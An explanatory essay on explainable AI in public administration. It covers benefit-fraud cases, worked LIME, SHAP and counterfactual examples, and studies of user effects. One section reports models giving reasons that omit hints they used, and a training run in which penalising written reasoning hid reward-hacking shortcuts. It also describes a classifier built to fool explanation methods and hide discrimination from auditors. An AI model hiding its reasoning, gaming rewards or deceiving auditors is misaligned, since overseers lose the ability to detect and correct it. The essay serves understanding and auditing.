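# Explainable AI in government decision-making: what it promises and whether it delivers

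## What is explainable AI, and why did governments turn to it?

Explainable AI (XAI) is a group of methods that give people reasons for an AI system's outputs, or an account of how the system works. The field grew large after 2016, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a programme to fund it. Public bodies turned to XAI for help in explaining their decisions. They use AI, and older kinds of automation, to help decide who receives a benefit or a visa, which claims an inspector should check for fraud, and where police should expect trouble. In most democracies the law requires them to give reasons for decisions of this weight, as Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*. Officials struggle to do so when they cannot tell why a system flagged a claim.

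### One claim, from data to decision

A kitchen hand who works for part of the year might claim unemployment benefit for the rest. The benefits agency has what she wrote on the form, her past claims and the earnings her employers reported to the tax office. A program uses these data to produce an output, which may be a sum of money, a yes or no, or a score for the risk that the claim is false. The agency can use the output as a recommendation to an official who makes the decision, which is called decision support, or it can make an automatic decision and send the letter without an official having read the file.

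The middle step comes in several forms, and much of the argument about XAI depends on which one an agency uses. The oldest is the hand-written rule. Programmers write benefit law as instructions, such as "if earnings in this fortnight exceed a certain amount, reduce the payment by so much." Florida, Texas and California all have eligibility systems of this kind. Rystrøm and colleagues trace the typical failure to a wrongly coded rule, or to a policy whose meaning changed when it was translated into software.

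With a learned model, nobody writes the rule. Developers collect past cases whose outcome they know, and a training procedure searches for the weights that best separate one outcome from the other. In logistic regression, one of the simplest such models, the result is a formula:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a fact about the case, such as the number of months since the last job. Each b is a weight that the procedure learned, and the outer part of the formula converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses logistic regression to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. An auditor can look at the weights and see which facts raise a family's score. This makes the model interpretable, meaning that it is simple enough for a person to read directly. A regression with thousands of variables would be too complex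 for that.

Deep neural networks and random forests (large collections of decision trees whose predictions are combined) use many interacting operations instead of a short sum. Agencies choose them because they often predict better, particularly from images or free text. But they are opaque models, or "black boxes", which means their users cannot follow how they get from input to output. Large language models are also opaque, and agencies usually have even less control over them. An outside company trained them on general text, not specifically for work such as benefit claims, and they produce prose, such as a summary of a file or an answer to a search.

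### Wrong outputs and opaque outputs

People often confuse two complaints about such systems. The first is that the outputs are wrong. A fraud model produces a false positive when it flags an honest claim and a false negative when it passes a dishonest one. Because fraud is rare, even a fairly good model produces many false positives. Suppose 200 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and the model catches 80 percent of those while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the honest ones. It flags 160 fraudulent claims and 490 honest ones. About three in four flagged claims are therefore honest, and the official reviewing them needs some way to tell which. Language models also produce invented facts, or "hallucinations", such as court cases or quotations that do not exist, written as fluently as the text around them.

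The other complaint is opacity. The sociologist Jenna Burrell separated three sources of it in 2016. One is secrecy, where the owner withholds the workings, as the Dutch state did with SyRI, a welfare-fraud system that a court in The Hague stopped in 2020. Another is lack of training, where the workings are open but the caseworker or claimant cannot read code or statistics. The last is complexity, which can leave even an expert with full access unable to follow the model. Most XAI methods address complexity, which publishing the workings does not reduce, but an agency can still keep the methods' results secret. Opacity also depends on who is looking, so Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, define it separately for developers, experts in the field where the model operates, and everyone else.

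Opacity and harm can occur separately. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a one-line rule that denies benefits to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment. Anyone can understand the rule, but it may still exclude women who took maternity leave, because the harm comes from how it applies to people's circumstances.

### Four failures

Campaigners most readily cite the Dutch childcare benefits affair as an example of opacity. From 2013, the tax authority used a model to give each application a risk score between 0 and 1. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the model adjusted itself with experience and flagged non-Dutch nationals more often than Dutch ones. A civil servant then had to review each flagged case by hand, with no information about why the score was high. Families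 were also told little. Eychenne's *In the Netherlands, a Discriminatory Algorithm has Impoverished Thousands of Families* describes a couple who had to prove in 2014 that they had spent their allowance on childcare. After they sent the details, the tax office asked for more documents without saying which ones, stopped the allowance, and demanded €7,000 back, then €9,000.

Opacity was only part of the problem, because the policy itself was discriminatory. From 2016, civil servants adjusted the model to give higher fraud scores to parents who were poor, single or of foreign nationality, according to a parliamentary report that The Parliament Magazine cites in *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports that the Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its use of dual-nationality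 data, which the regulator called unlawful and discriminatory. An explanation might have shown the reviewing official that nationality had raised a score, but the civil servants who adjusted the model already knew that.

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system, MiDAS, find claimants guilty of fraud, often without review by an official. The system compared claimants' records with employers' records and sent out a questionnaire when the two disagreed, often to an online account that the person no longer checked. It treated a failure to reply as evidence of guilt. The state later reviewed these automatic findings and judged about 93 percent of them wrong. The agency had chosen to remove caseworkers, who might have noticed the errors, from these decisions, so no caseworker would have read a better explanation of the findings.

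Australia's Robodebt scheme is harder to use as a case for XAI, because it used simple arithmetic and no learned model. The lawyer Raymond Sun says in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* that it was not technically an AI system. Australian benefits depend on what a person earned in each fortnight. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the scheme took a person's yearly income from the tax office, averaged it over the year's fortnights, and compared the average with the earnings the person had reported. If the average was higher, the agency invited the person to disprove the difference and demanded repayment from those who could not.

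The kitchen hand earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$13,000 in all, then loses her job and truthfully reports no income while on benefit. Averaging assigns her A$500 in every fortnight, so she appears to have concealed A$500 in each of the thirteen fortnights for which she claimed, and she has to find old payslips to show otherwise. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford, in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, said experts had long known that benefit recipients' earnings vary through the year. The scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

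The fault here was an error and a policy that protected it. Secrecy helped protect it for a while, because the proposal that Cabinet ministers approved in 2015 did not mention averaging or the legal doubts about it. But by the end of 2016 critics were saying in public that the averaging was inaccurate and perhaps unlawful. The department paused the scheme in January 2017, then resumed it after the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government, found in April that it complied with the law. The scheme stopped only after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging broke social security law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that one senior official misled colleagues during the drafting of the proposal and that another misled the Ombudsman. It classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct.

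So for nearly three years, outsiders understood the rule well enough to say what was wrong with it, yet the government kept issuing debts. An explanation can expose an error, but someone with the power to correct it must be willing to do so, or a court must force them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) seems to have drawn that conclusion. It recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language and open their rules to independent experts. It also called for a clear path to review and a body with the power to audit such systems.

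The newest failures involve text. In October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham, a local body that advises on public events, recommended that no supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv get tickets for a match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police then supplied a written report for a review of that recommendation. The report listed a November 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable told inspectors and a parliamentary committee that the force had not used AI. Another interviewee told the inspectors that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, according to Cooke (2026), *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*. The chief constable later admitted this in a letter to MPs, Computing reports in *West Midlands police admit AI error*.

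Copilot's error did not cause the ban, because the group had already given its advice on 16 October, before the invented match appeared in the report for its 24 October meeting. Cooke, then chief inspector of constabulary, also listed at least seven other inaccuracies in that report, most of them exaggerations of what Dutch police had described, and concluded that confirmation bias had shaped the force's case. The AI error got through because it suited that case and not all of the material had gone through the force's own intelligence checks. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the inspectorate's final report recommends that chief constables introduce quality checks for any intelligence product made with the help of AI.

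Prosecutors have had the same trouble. In July 2026 the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, admitted that it had cited cases invented by AI to the High Court in an extradition appeal. In the autumn the court found that a senior prosecutor's written reasons for continuing a case against a child relied three times on a 2024 judgment that does not exist. The judges did not say how the citation got there, so AI use is only suspected, and they held that the false citation made no difference to the outcome (Rose, 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*). By then Lee (2026), a barrister, had recorded a hundred such cases, suspected and confirmed, across the UK in the *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

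In both the police report and the extradition appeal, the problem was an error and then a failure to check for it. Opacity mattered less than one might think, because looking up a football result doesn't require knowing how a language model works. But these cases raise a new problem for XAI, because the false material appeared among the reasons for a decision, where an explanation would normally go.

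In *AI in Government & what happens without explainability*, Harris (2025) argues from failures of this sort that governments should use only explainable systems for consequential decisions and keep general-purpose AI for low-risk work such as fixing grammar. Harris also argues that older systems at least had defined data, reproducible results and logic that an investigator could trace, and that established correction procedures kept them in check. Robodebt's data, results and logic fit this description well, but correction procedures did a poor job of keeping it in check.

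### From rule traces to DARPA

People wanted computers to explain their decisions long before the current models existed. MYCIN, a research program that Stanford University built in the early 1970s to diagnose blood infections, was an expert system, meaning that its developers wrote specialists' knowledge into it as several hundred if-then rules. A doctor could ask how MYCIN had reached a diagnosis, and it would print the rules it had used. This rule trace was exact because the program worked by applying those rules, but it did not show whether the rules were good. A complete rule trace in a Robodebt letter would have helped the recipient dispute the debt by showing the division by 26, but it would not have corrected the calculation.

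This arrangement did not work for learned models such as neural networks, which contain no rules to print. By the 1990s researchers were trying to extract readable rules from trained networks. The work stayed fairly specialised until the 2010s, when opaque models began to outperform the alternatives and governments and companies started using them. DARPA's programme followed in 2016. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation the same year, and many lawyers interpreted it as including a right to an explanation of automated decisions, so organisations might need to explain such decisions to comply with the law.

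Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* gives a common definition of explainable AI's goal, which is to create techniques that let human users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage AI". It also reports that DARPA's programme aimed for explanations that would show users a system's rationale, strengths, weaknesses and likely future behaviour, and so help them work better with it.

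The programme's lasting effect was to favour post-hoc explanations, which a second procedure computes after the fact for a model that nobody can read. With an interpretable model, the explanation comes from reading the model itself. Afroogh and colleagues complain that under DARPA's influence interpretable models became an afterthought, although researchers had worked on them for decades. The difference matters to an agency because reading the Allegheny weights shows what the model computes, while a post-hoc explanation is usually an approximation. Its faithfulness, the degree to which it describes what the model actually did, has to be established case by case.

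Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation gives the reasons for one output, such as that the model flagged a claim mainly because reported and recorded earnings didn't match. A global explanation describes how the system works in general, for instance that gaps in earnings count for a lot and the claimant's age for little. A claimant mostly wants a local explanation. An auditor or member of parliament checking whether a system treats foreign nationals differently needs a global one, because no single case will reveal the pattern. A 2020 study of 20 organisations, described by Brookings, found that local methods were much more widely used and global ones much harder to build. Most of those organisations used explanations internally, so that engineers could check their own models, and few explanations reached the people affected by the models' outputs.

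### Why an explanation should help

The case for XAI in government is that explanations help people understand a system's decisions, so that officials can detect errors, citizens can contest them, and both come to trust the system. For example, a fraud model flags the kitchen hand's claim, and the system shows the official the reason: her reported earnings fall short of the tax record. The official checks the record, sees that it covers months when she was not on benefit, and overrules the flag. If the official misses this, the letter to the kitchen hand gives the same reason, and she answers it with her payslips. Over time, officials and citizens see that mistakes come to light, and they trust the system more.

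The argument is attractive, but any step in it could turn out to be false. The explanation on the screen may not reflect how the model produced its result. The official may find the explanation clear but still be unable to predict how the system would handle the next claim. An official with two hundred flags to clear before the weekend may read a good explanation and approve the flag regardless. The claimant may understand the letter but have no payslips, or no one to send them to. Researchers have tested these steps unevenly. Much of the work examines effects on users, namely trust, transparency, understandability, usability and fairness, but not whether anyone caught a mistake.

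Trust is the least straightforward of these. In 2020, students in England learned that a simple algorithm had set their exam grades partly on their schools' past results, which favoured rich schools. Brookings uses the protests that followed to argue that understanding a biased system does little to make people trust it. DARPA's stated aim was for users to trust systems "appropriately", so by that standard their distrust should count as a success. How much trust is warranted depends on how reliable a system is, so a good explanation of a bad system should lower trust. An agency that adopts XAI to raise public confidence has a different aim, and a survey that records only whether trust rose cannot show whether the increase was warranted.

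## How is an explanation produced, and is it true to the model?

An explanation can lower trust in a bad system only if it accurately describes what that system did. Its accuracy depends a lot on the method used to produce it, and the methods are easiest to compare on a score simple enough to calculate by hand.

Suppose the benefits agency's fraud model uses three yes-or-no inputs. A means that the claimant's income changed during the year, B that the claimant has a new address, and C that a form is missing from the file. The agency flags any claim that scores above 50. This invented model gives the following scores:

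| Inputs present | none | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 70 |

The kitchen hand lost her job, moved somewhere cheaper and forgot to send a form. All three inputs are present, so her claim scores 70 and the system flags it.

### Models that people can read

If programmers had written this score by hand, they might have used four rules. Every claim starts at 10 points. A change of income adds 20, and a missing form adds 10. A change of income together with a new address adds another 30. These rules reproduce all eight scores in the table.

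For the kitchen hand, a rule trace like MYCIN's would read 10 + 20 + 10 + 30 = 70, exactly the addition that the program did. It would also show that, oddly, moving house adds nothing by itself but adds 30 points for somebody whose income changed. A caseworker might reasonably want to know why, but the trace won't include the programmers' reasons, which were never in the code. A large benefits system can also produce a trace many pages long, and then somebody has to choose which lines go into the letter.

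A learned model, which researchers compared with hand-written business rules in a Dutch experiment on visa decisions, can be just as readable if its developers limit the form it may take. They might allow only a points score with whole-number weights, or a rule list a few lines long, and let the training procedure find the best model within that limit. The generalised additive model leaves more room. Each input contributes through a curve of its own, and the model adds up the results:

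score = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Developers can plot each curve, so an auditor can see, for example, that the score climbs during the first three months without work and then levels off. Some versions also allow terms for pairs of inputs, which the invented score would need to add its extra 30 points. The model that Amsterdam tried on welfare applications belongs to this family.

### LIME: fitting a simple model nearby

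Now suppose the agency rents its scoring system from a company. It can submit a claim and get a score back, but it cannot see the rules. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro and Singh, 2016) introduced a method for this situation called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). "Model-agnostic" means that it works on any model, since it needs only inputs and outputs.

LIME starts from the case in question and makes many altered copies of it. The opaque model scores every copy. LIME then looks for a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, that comes close to those scores, and it counts copies that resemble the original more heavily. In symbols, it chooses the simple model g that makes this total as small as possible, with a penalty for using many inputs:

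Σ w(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f is the opaque model, each z is an altered copy of the original, and w(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. The weights in g are the explanation. This type of explanation is called a feature attribution, and it assigns each input a share of the output.

LIME has exposed real faults in models. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) includes a well-known demonstration in which a random forest of 500 trees classified newsgroup posts as Christian or atheist with 92.4 percent accuracy on the test posts. LIME removed and restored words and recorded how the predicted probabilities changed. Some of the words that mattered most, such as "Posting", came from the posts' headers and had nothing to do with religion. The forest had learned a quirk of that collection and would have failed on other texts, a fault that its test accuracy did not reveal.

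The kitchen hand's example has only eight possible claims, so the fit can be worked out in full. If all eight count equally, the best weighted sum gives 35 points to the change of income, 15 to the new address and 10 to the missing form. If a claim's weight halves with each difference from hers, the figures become 40, 20 and 10. As the weighting favours the nearest claims more strongly, the figures approach 50, 30 and 10. Each set is right for some definition of "nearby", which the analyst chooses.

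None of the three reveals the rule about pairs. A weighted sum cannot represent 30 points that are added only when A and B occur together, so the fit spreads them over both inputs. With equal weights, it also puts her total at 62.5, which is slightly wrong. In a real model with hundreds of inputs, LIME can score only a random sample of the possible copies, and a different sample may produce a different explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) traces part of LIME's uncertainty to this sampling.

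### SHAP: sharing out the points

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed a formula from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley had used it to divide a joint payoff fairly among players. In their method, SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), the inputs are the players and the score is the payoff. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

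The sum runs over every group S of the other inputs, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S are present. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second bracket is the number of points i adds to a claim that already has the inputs in S. So the formula amounts to adding the inputs one at a time, in every order, and averaging what each one adds.

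The fraud score's three inputs can be added in six orders. A change of income adds 20 points if it comes before the new address and 50 if it comes after. Each happens in half of the orders, so the share for the change of income is the average, 35. A new address adds nothing before the change of income and 30 after it, which averages to 15. The missing form always adds 10. The shares sum to 60, the difference between the empty claim's score of 10 and the kitchen hand's 70. They match LIME's figures with equal weights because this model combines at most two inputs at a time. In more complicated models the two methods can give different figures.

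SHAP owes much of its authority to a theorem. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) lists its three conditions: local accuracy (the shares add up to the output), missingness (an absent input gets no share) and consistency (if a model changes so that an input adds more, that input's share does not fall). Lundberg and Lee showed that only one way of dividing the output among the inputs meets all three, but the theorem applies only after somebody has chosen what to compare the claim with.

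The shares above compare the kitchen hand with a claimant who has none of the three inputs. An agency could just as reasonably compare her with other seasonal workers, whose incomes all changed too. Their claims have no new address or missing form, and score 30. Measured against that score, her change of income gets 0 points, her new address 30 and her missing form 10. The main reason for the flag is now her address instead of her income, although the model, the claim and the formula are the same.

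The amount of computation required forces more choices. An exact calculation takes eight scores for three inputs but more than a billion for thirty, so SHAP software usually estimates the shares. The general-purpose version treats inputs as independent, which they seldom are. It may combine facts from different claimants and have the model score a person with no employer and a steady salary. The model's scores for such people have little to do with its scores for real applicants.

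An attribution also leaves out why an input matters. *The Need for Standardized Explainability* (2020) includes a SHAP analysis that ranked "different" as the most important word in one text. A developer might take that as a hint that something is wrong, but a claimant could do little with it.

### Counterfactuals: what would have had to differ

A counterfactual explanation skips the shares and names a change that would have altered the outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it in 2017 as a way to inform people about automated decisions without opening the model. The software searches for the altered claim x′ that is closest to the real claim x and falls on the other side of the threshold:

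minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≤ 50

If d is the number of changed inputs, the kitchen hand's claim has two equally good answers. She would have scored 20 if her income had not changed, or 40 if her address had not changed, and either score would have removed the flag. If the form had not been missing, she would have scored 60 and still been flagged.

| Input | SHAP, against an empty claim | SHAP, against seasonal workers | LIME, nearer claims weighted more | Score without this input |
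|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: income changed | 35 | 0 | 40 | 20, no flag |
| B: new address | 15 | 30 | 20 | 40, no flag |
| C: form missing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 60, still flagged |

A letter based on SHAP would list her income as the main reason, her address as a lesser one and the form as a small one. A letter based on counterfactuals would treat income and address alike and leave out the form. The form is the only one of the three she can fix, so after a SHAP letter she might post it and expect the flag to disappear. The counterfactual letter would prevent that mistake but otherwise help her little, since she cannot undo the loss of her job or move back into a flat that someone else now rents.

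Both letters are faithful to the model. SHAP gives the average effect of an input over many hypothetical claims, while the counterfactual gives the effect of one change to her claim. Someone who could read the four rules would need neither method, because the rules account for both results. SHAP splits the 30 points for the combination evenly between A and B, but removing either input takes away all 30.

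None of these numbers show whether the kitchen hand committed fraud. She reported everything truthfully, but a dishonest claimant with the same three facts would get the same 70 points and the same two letters. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between asking why a system denied a loan applicant credit and asking why she is not creditworthy. The paper adds that even data scientists with experience in causal research confuse the two. An explanation of the model answers only the first question. To find out whether the kitchen hand committed fraud, someone still has to check her payslips.

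### Disagreement and manipulation

Researchers had established by about 2022 that such conflicts are common outside invented examples. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) applied six explanation methods to models trained on four datasets. The methods often disagreed, for instance about which inputs mattered most. Practitioners questioned for the study tended to resolve these disagreements by rules of thumb.

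Some of this disagreement, such as that between SHAP and the counterfactual, is harmless because the methods measure different things. It is more worrying when one method gives different explanations of the same decision. Martens and colleagues describe a bank that runs SHAP twice on one loan decision and gets two different sets of "important" inputs. The only difference between the runs is the random seed, an arbitrary number that starts the sampling procedure. An agency can reduce the problem by taking more samples, but a claimant who has received one letter cannot know whether a second run would have produced a different explanation.

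A dishonest supplier can also design a model to produce misleading explanations. LIME and SHAP both run the model on altered copies of cases, many of which resemble no real person. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a classifier that first guessed whether a case was real or an altered copy. It applied a discriminatory rule, such as one based on race alone, to real people and a harmless rule to the copies. The explanations then tended to point to the harmless input, although race decided every real case. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. An auditor who relies on these explanations could therefore pass a system that discriminates. Tests on real records, or access to the code, would give better protection.

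An organisation can also manipulate explanations without a special classifier, by choosing which of several true counterfactuals to disclose. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a woman she would have got the loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller request. It doesn't tell her that the model would also have approved her if she were a man. The bank's explanation is still faithful to the model. The Dutch tax authority gave no reasons for its decisions, but if it had, it could have left out nationality in the same way. Faithfulness alone is therefore too weak a standard for a public body, which also has to show that it did not select the reasons to suit itself.

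By 2025 and 2026 the critics had moved from documenting failures to doubting the whole approach. Afroogh and colleagues define XAI in a way that means a post-hoc explanation must be unfaithful to the model, or its faithfulness must be unknown. They reason that if a second model matched the opaque one completely, people could read the second model instead, and there would be no opacity left to explain.

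The argument works well against an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model, as global explanations usually are, but it is much weaker against a narrow statement. "Without the new address, this claim would have scored 40" describes very little of the model, but it is exactly true, and anyone with access can check it by resubmitting the claim. Afroogh and colleagues list completeness and faithfulness as separate properties, and an agency can often give an explanation that is faithful but incomplete if it states no more than it has checked.

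### Reasons that language models write

If a language model summarises the kitchen hand's file and recommends an investigation, an official can ask it why and get a fluent paragraph that reads far better than a list of points. But the model generates that paragraph as it generates everything else, a word or part of a word at a time, each chosen to fit the text so far. The result is new text that suits the recommendation, and nothing in this process ensures that it matches what produced the recommendation.

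Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is more closely connected to the result, because the model uses those words when it writes the answer, but experiments have shown that the connection is still loose. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) slipped hints into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a recent model from the AI company Anthropic, used a hint, its chain of thought mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

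Training can weaken the connection further. Developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks, and sometimes it finds a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the work. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. During the run, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

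*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the fuller account in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words about shortcuts became 61 percent rarer in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 percent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away. In a comparable run, after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which makes the penalty the likely cause. The run was small and did not involve a production model or benefit claims. Even so, an agency could repeat the mistake by asking a supplier to train a model until its stated reasons no longer mention nationality. The resulting model may still use nationality without mentioning it.

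The alternative is to look at the model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes before producing each word. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe such a list in words and a second copy to rebuild the list from the description alone. If the rebuilt list is close to the original, the description must have preserved much of the original's information. When Anthropic audited its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method found cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention one. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the team checked its case studies with other methods.

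Nobody can yet fully explain what a large model does. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that should produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al.) described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better than seeking a complete account, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it, but Anthropic's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Models' written reasoning may also be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out how.

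Most public bodies couldn't use these tools on a rented model. Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, point out that the big commercial models run on their owners' servers, where customers cannot inspect the internal numbers. They also doubt that inspection would help a layperson, and ask what someone with no AI training could do with knowing what activates neuron 2142.

They suggest explaining what surrounds the model. When software searches for documents and passes them to a language model, an official can read those documents. Software can also break a question into smaller ones whose answers are easier to check. If Copilot had been asked for the date, ground and score of the match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham, it would have had to give details that a police officer could look up in a minute.

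An agency can also use the counterfactual method. It can change only the nationality in a file and run the file again several times, because a language model's output varies. If the recommendations shift, nationality affects them, whether or not it appears in the written reasons.

### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Part of her argument is that a post-hoc explanation will be wrong in some cases, and the official who reads it has no way to tell which. An agency gains nothing by taking that risk if an interpretable model predicts equally well.

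Much therefore depends on whether readable models predict as well as complex ones. Lundberg and Lee start from a tension between accuracy and interpretability, since complex models often get the best results on large datasets. Rudin says it is a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability, especially with tables of meaningful facts such as age, income and months out of work. Most of the data a benefits agency holds about a claimant is of that kind.

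The best-known evidence for Rudin's side comes from American criminal courts, where judges have used COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. Its maker keeps the formula secret and collects up to 137 facts about a person. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) got about the same accuracy using only age and number of previous convictions. Both were right in roughly two cases out of three. Rudin gives a similarly accurate rule list, which predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three.

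In a larger test, Salganik and colleagues (2020) gave 160 research teams thousands of facts about several thousand American families and asked them to predict outcomes such as eviction and a child's school grades. Even the best entries predicted poorly, and only slightly better than a simple regression with four inputs. This is probably the strongest reason to expect that simple models would lose little accuracy in welfare work, because when people's lives are this hard to predict, a complex model has few extra patterns to find.

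The evidence does not cover every task. A list of three rules cannot read a scanned medical letter. Even for data in tables, results from courts and family surveys cannot establish what will happen with one agency's claims. Publishing a readable model also carries a risk, because people can learn from it exactly what to hide. Martens and colleagues make this point about a counterfactual that reveals a bank's income threshold, and a complete points score would reveal far more.

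An agency can measure how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable model if it trains both kinds of model on the same past claims and tests them on others. In the earlier example of 10,000 claims, the model wrongly flagged 5 percent of the honest ones, or 490 people. Even one percentage point more would matter, because a readable model that wrongly flagged 6 percent would flag 588 honest people. The agency would have to weigh the harm to those 98 additional people against its ability to give all 588 the actual reason for the flag.

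## What are explanations meant to do for users, and how well has that been studied?

An explanation can describe the model faithfully and still not help the official or claimant who reads it. To learn whether it helps, researchers have to show it to people and record what they think and do. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (Haque, Islam and Mikalef, 2022) gathered the studies that had done so by mid-2022 and sorted their results into five effects: trust, transparency, understandability, usability and fairness. The list covers most of what XAI's supporters hope for, but it omits control, which an official needs to overrule a machine.

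The reviewers last searched two databases of academic papers, Scopus and Web of Science, on 15 July 2022, with no earliest date. Removing duplicates, papers in other languages and anything that was not a journal or conference paper left 1,707 articles. The reviewers rejected 1,190 based on their titles and abstracts, read the other 517 in full, and kept 58 empirical studies centred on end users. Of these, 45 were conference papers, and 53 had appeared between the start of 2018 and the July 2022 search.

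### Four qualities and five effects

Haque and colleagues judge an explanation by four qualities taken from Wixom and Todd's 2005 study of information systems in general. Format is how the explanation presents information, as text, pictures, speech or a mixture. Completeness is whether users get everything they need, including extra detail when they ask for it. Accuracy is how correct users believe the information to be, and currency is how up to date they believe it is. A letter to the kitchen hand could be complete and well laid out but fail on currency if the agency had not yet loaded her employer's last payroll report.

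Accuracy in this sense is a belief, so it differs from faithfulness. Researchers built a classifier to fool LIME and SHAP, and an auditor might well have rated the misleading explanations of it as accurate.

Users also differ in when they want an explanation and what they want it to include. Most of the systems in the review showed an explanation automatically with each output, and users generally wanted it brief, with more available on request. Doctors wanted supporting material such as earlier diagnoses. People who used an AI drawing tool preferred to keep drawing and ask for an explanation when they wanted one.

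The five effects come from an earlier review by Laato, Tiainen and colleagues, *How to explain AI systems to end users*, which defines most of them more precisely. Haque and colleagues do not define usability, but Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, use a standard definition from research on software. Together these give the following meanings, each with one finding that Haque and colleagues report:

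| Effect | Meaning | A finding |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Users believe the system is honest and works as intended | Trust rose and fell with the accuracy that users heard about and the accuracy they saw |
| Transparency | The system discloses information about how it works | Greater transparency made decision systems for self-driving cars more complex and slower |
| Understandability | Users can form an accurate picture of how the system works | Counterfactual explanations helped expert users understand the factors behind a decision |
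| Usability | Users can do their task successfully, efficiently and with satisfaction | Users of navigation software wanted to feel in control and to accept or reject its suggestions |
| Fairness | Users feel that the decisions are right and just | Explanations of individual predictions made a system seem fairer |

By these definitions, trust and fairness are entirely matters of opinion. An outsider could assess transparency by listing what a system discloses, but Laato and colleagues found that researchers mostly studied it from the users' point of view. Users can be badly wrong about how a system works. In one study that Laato and colleagues describe, some Netflix customers thought the recommendation system used far more information about them than it did, while others didn't know that it also used other customers' data.

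### What happened to control

Laato and colleagues had searched the same two databases in October 2020 and selected 25 studies. Their five goals for explanations were understandability, trustworthiness, transparency, fairness and controllability (users' sense of control over the system). They mentioned usability and satisfaction only as general goals that are not specific to AI. Haque and colleagues report this list correctly when they discuss earlier reviews, but they replace controllability with usability when they adopt the list for their own review. They do not explain the change, although Islam is an author of both reviews.

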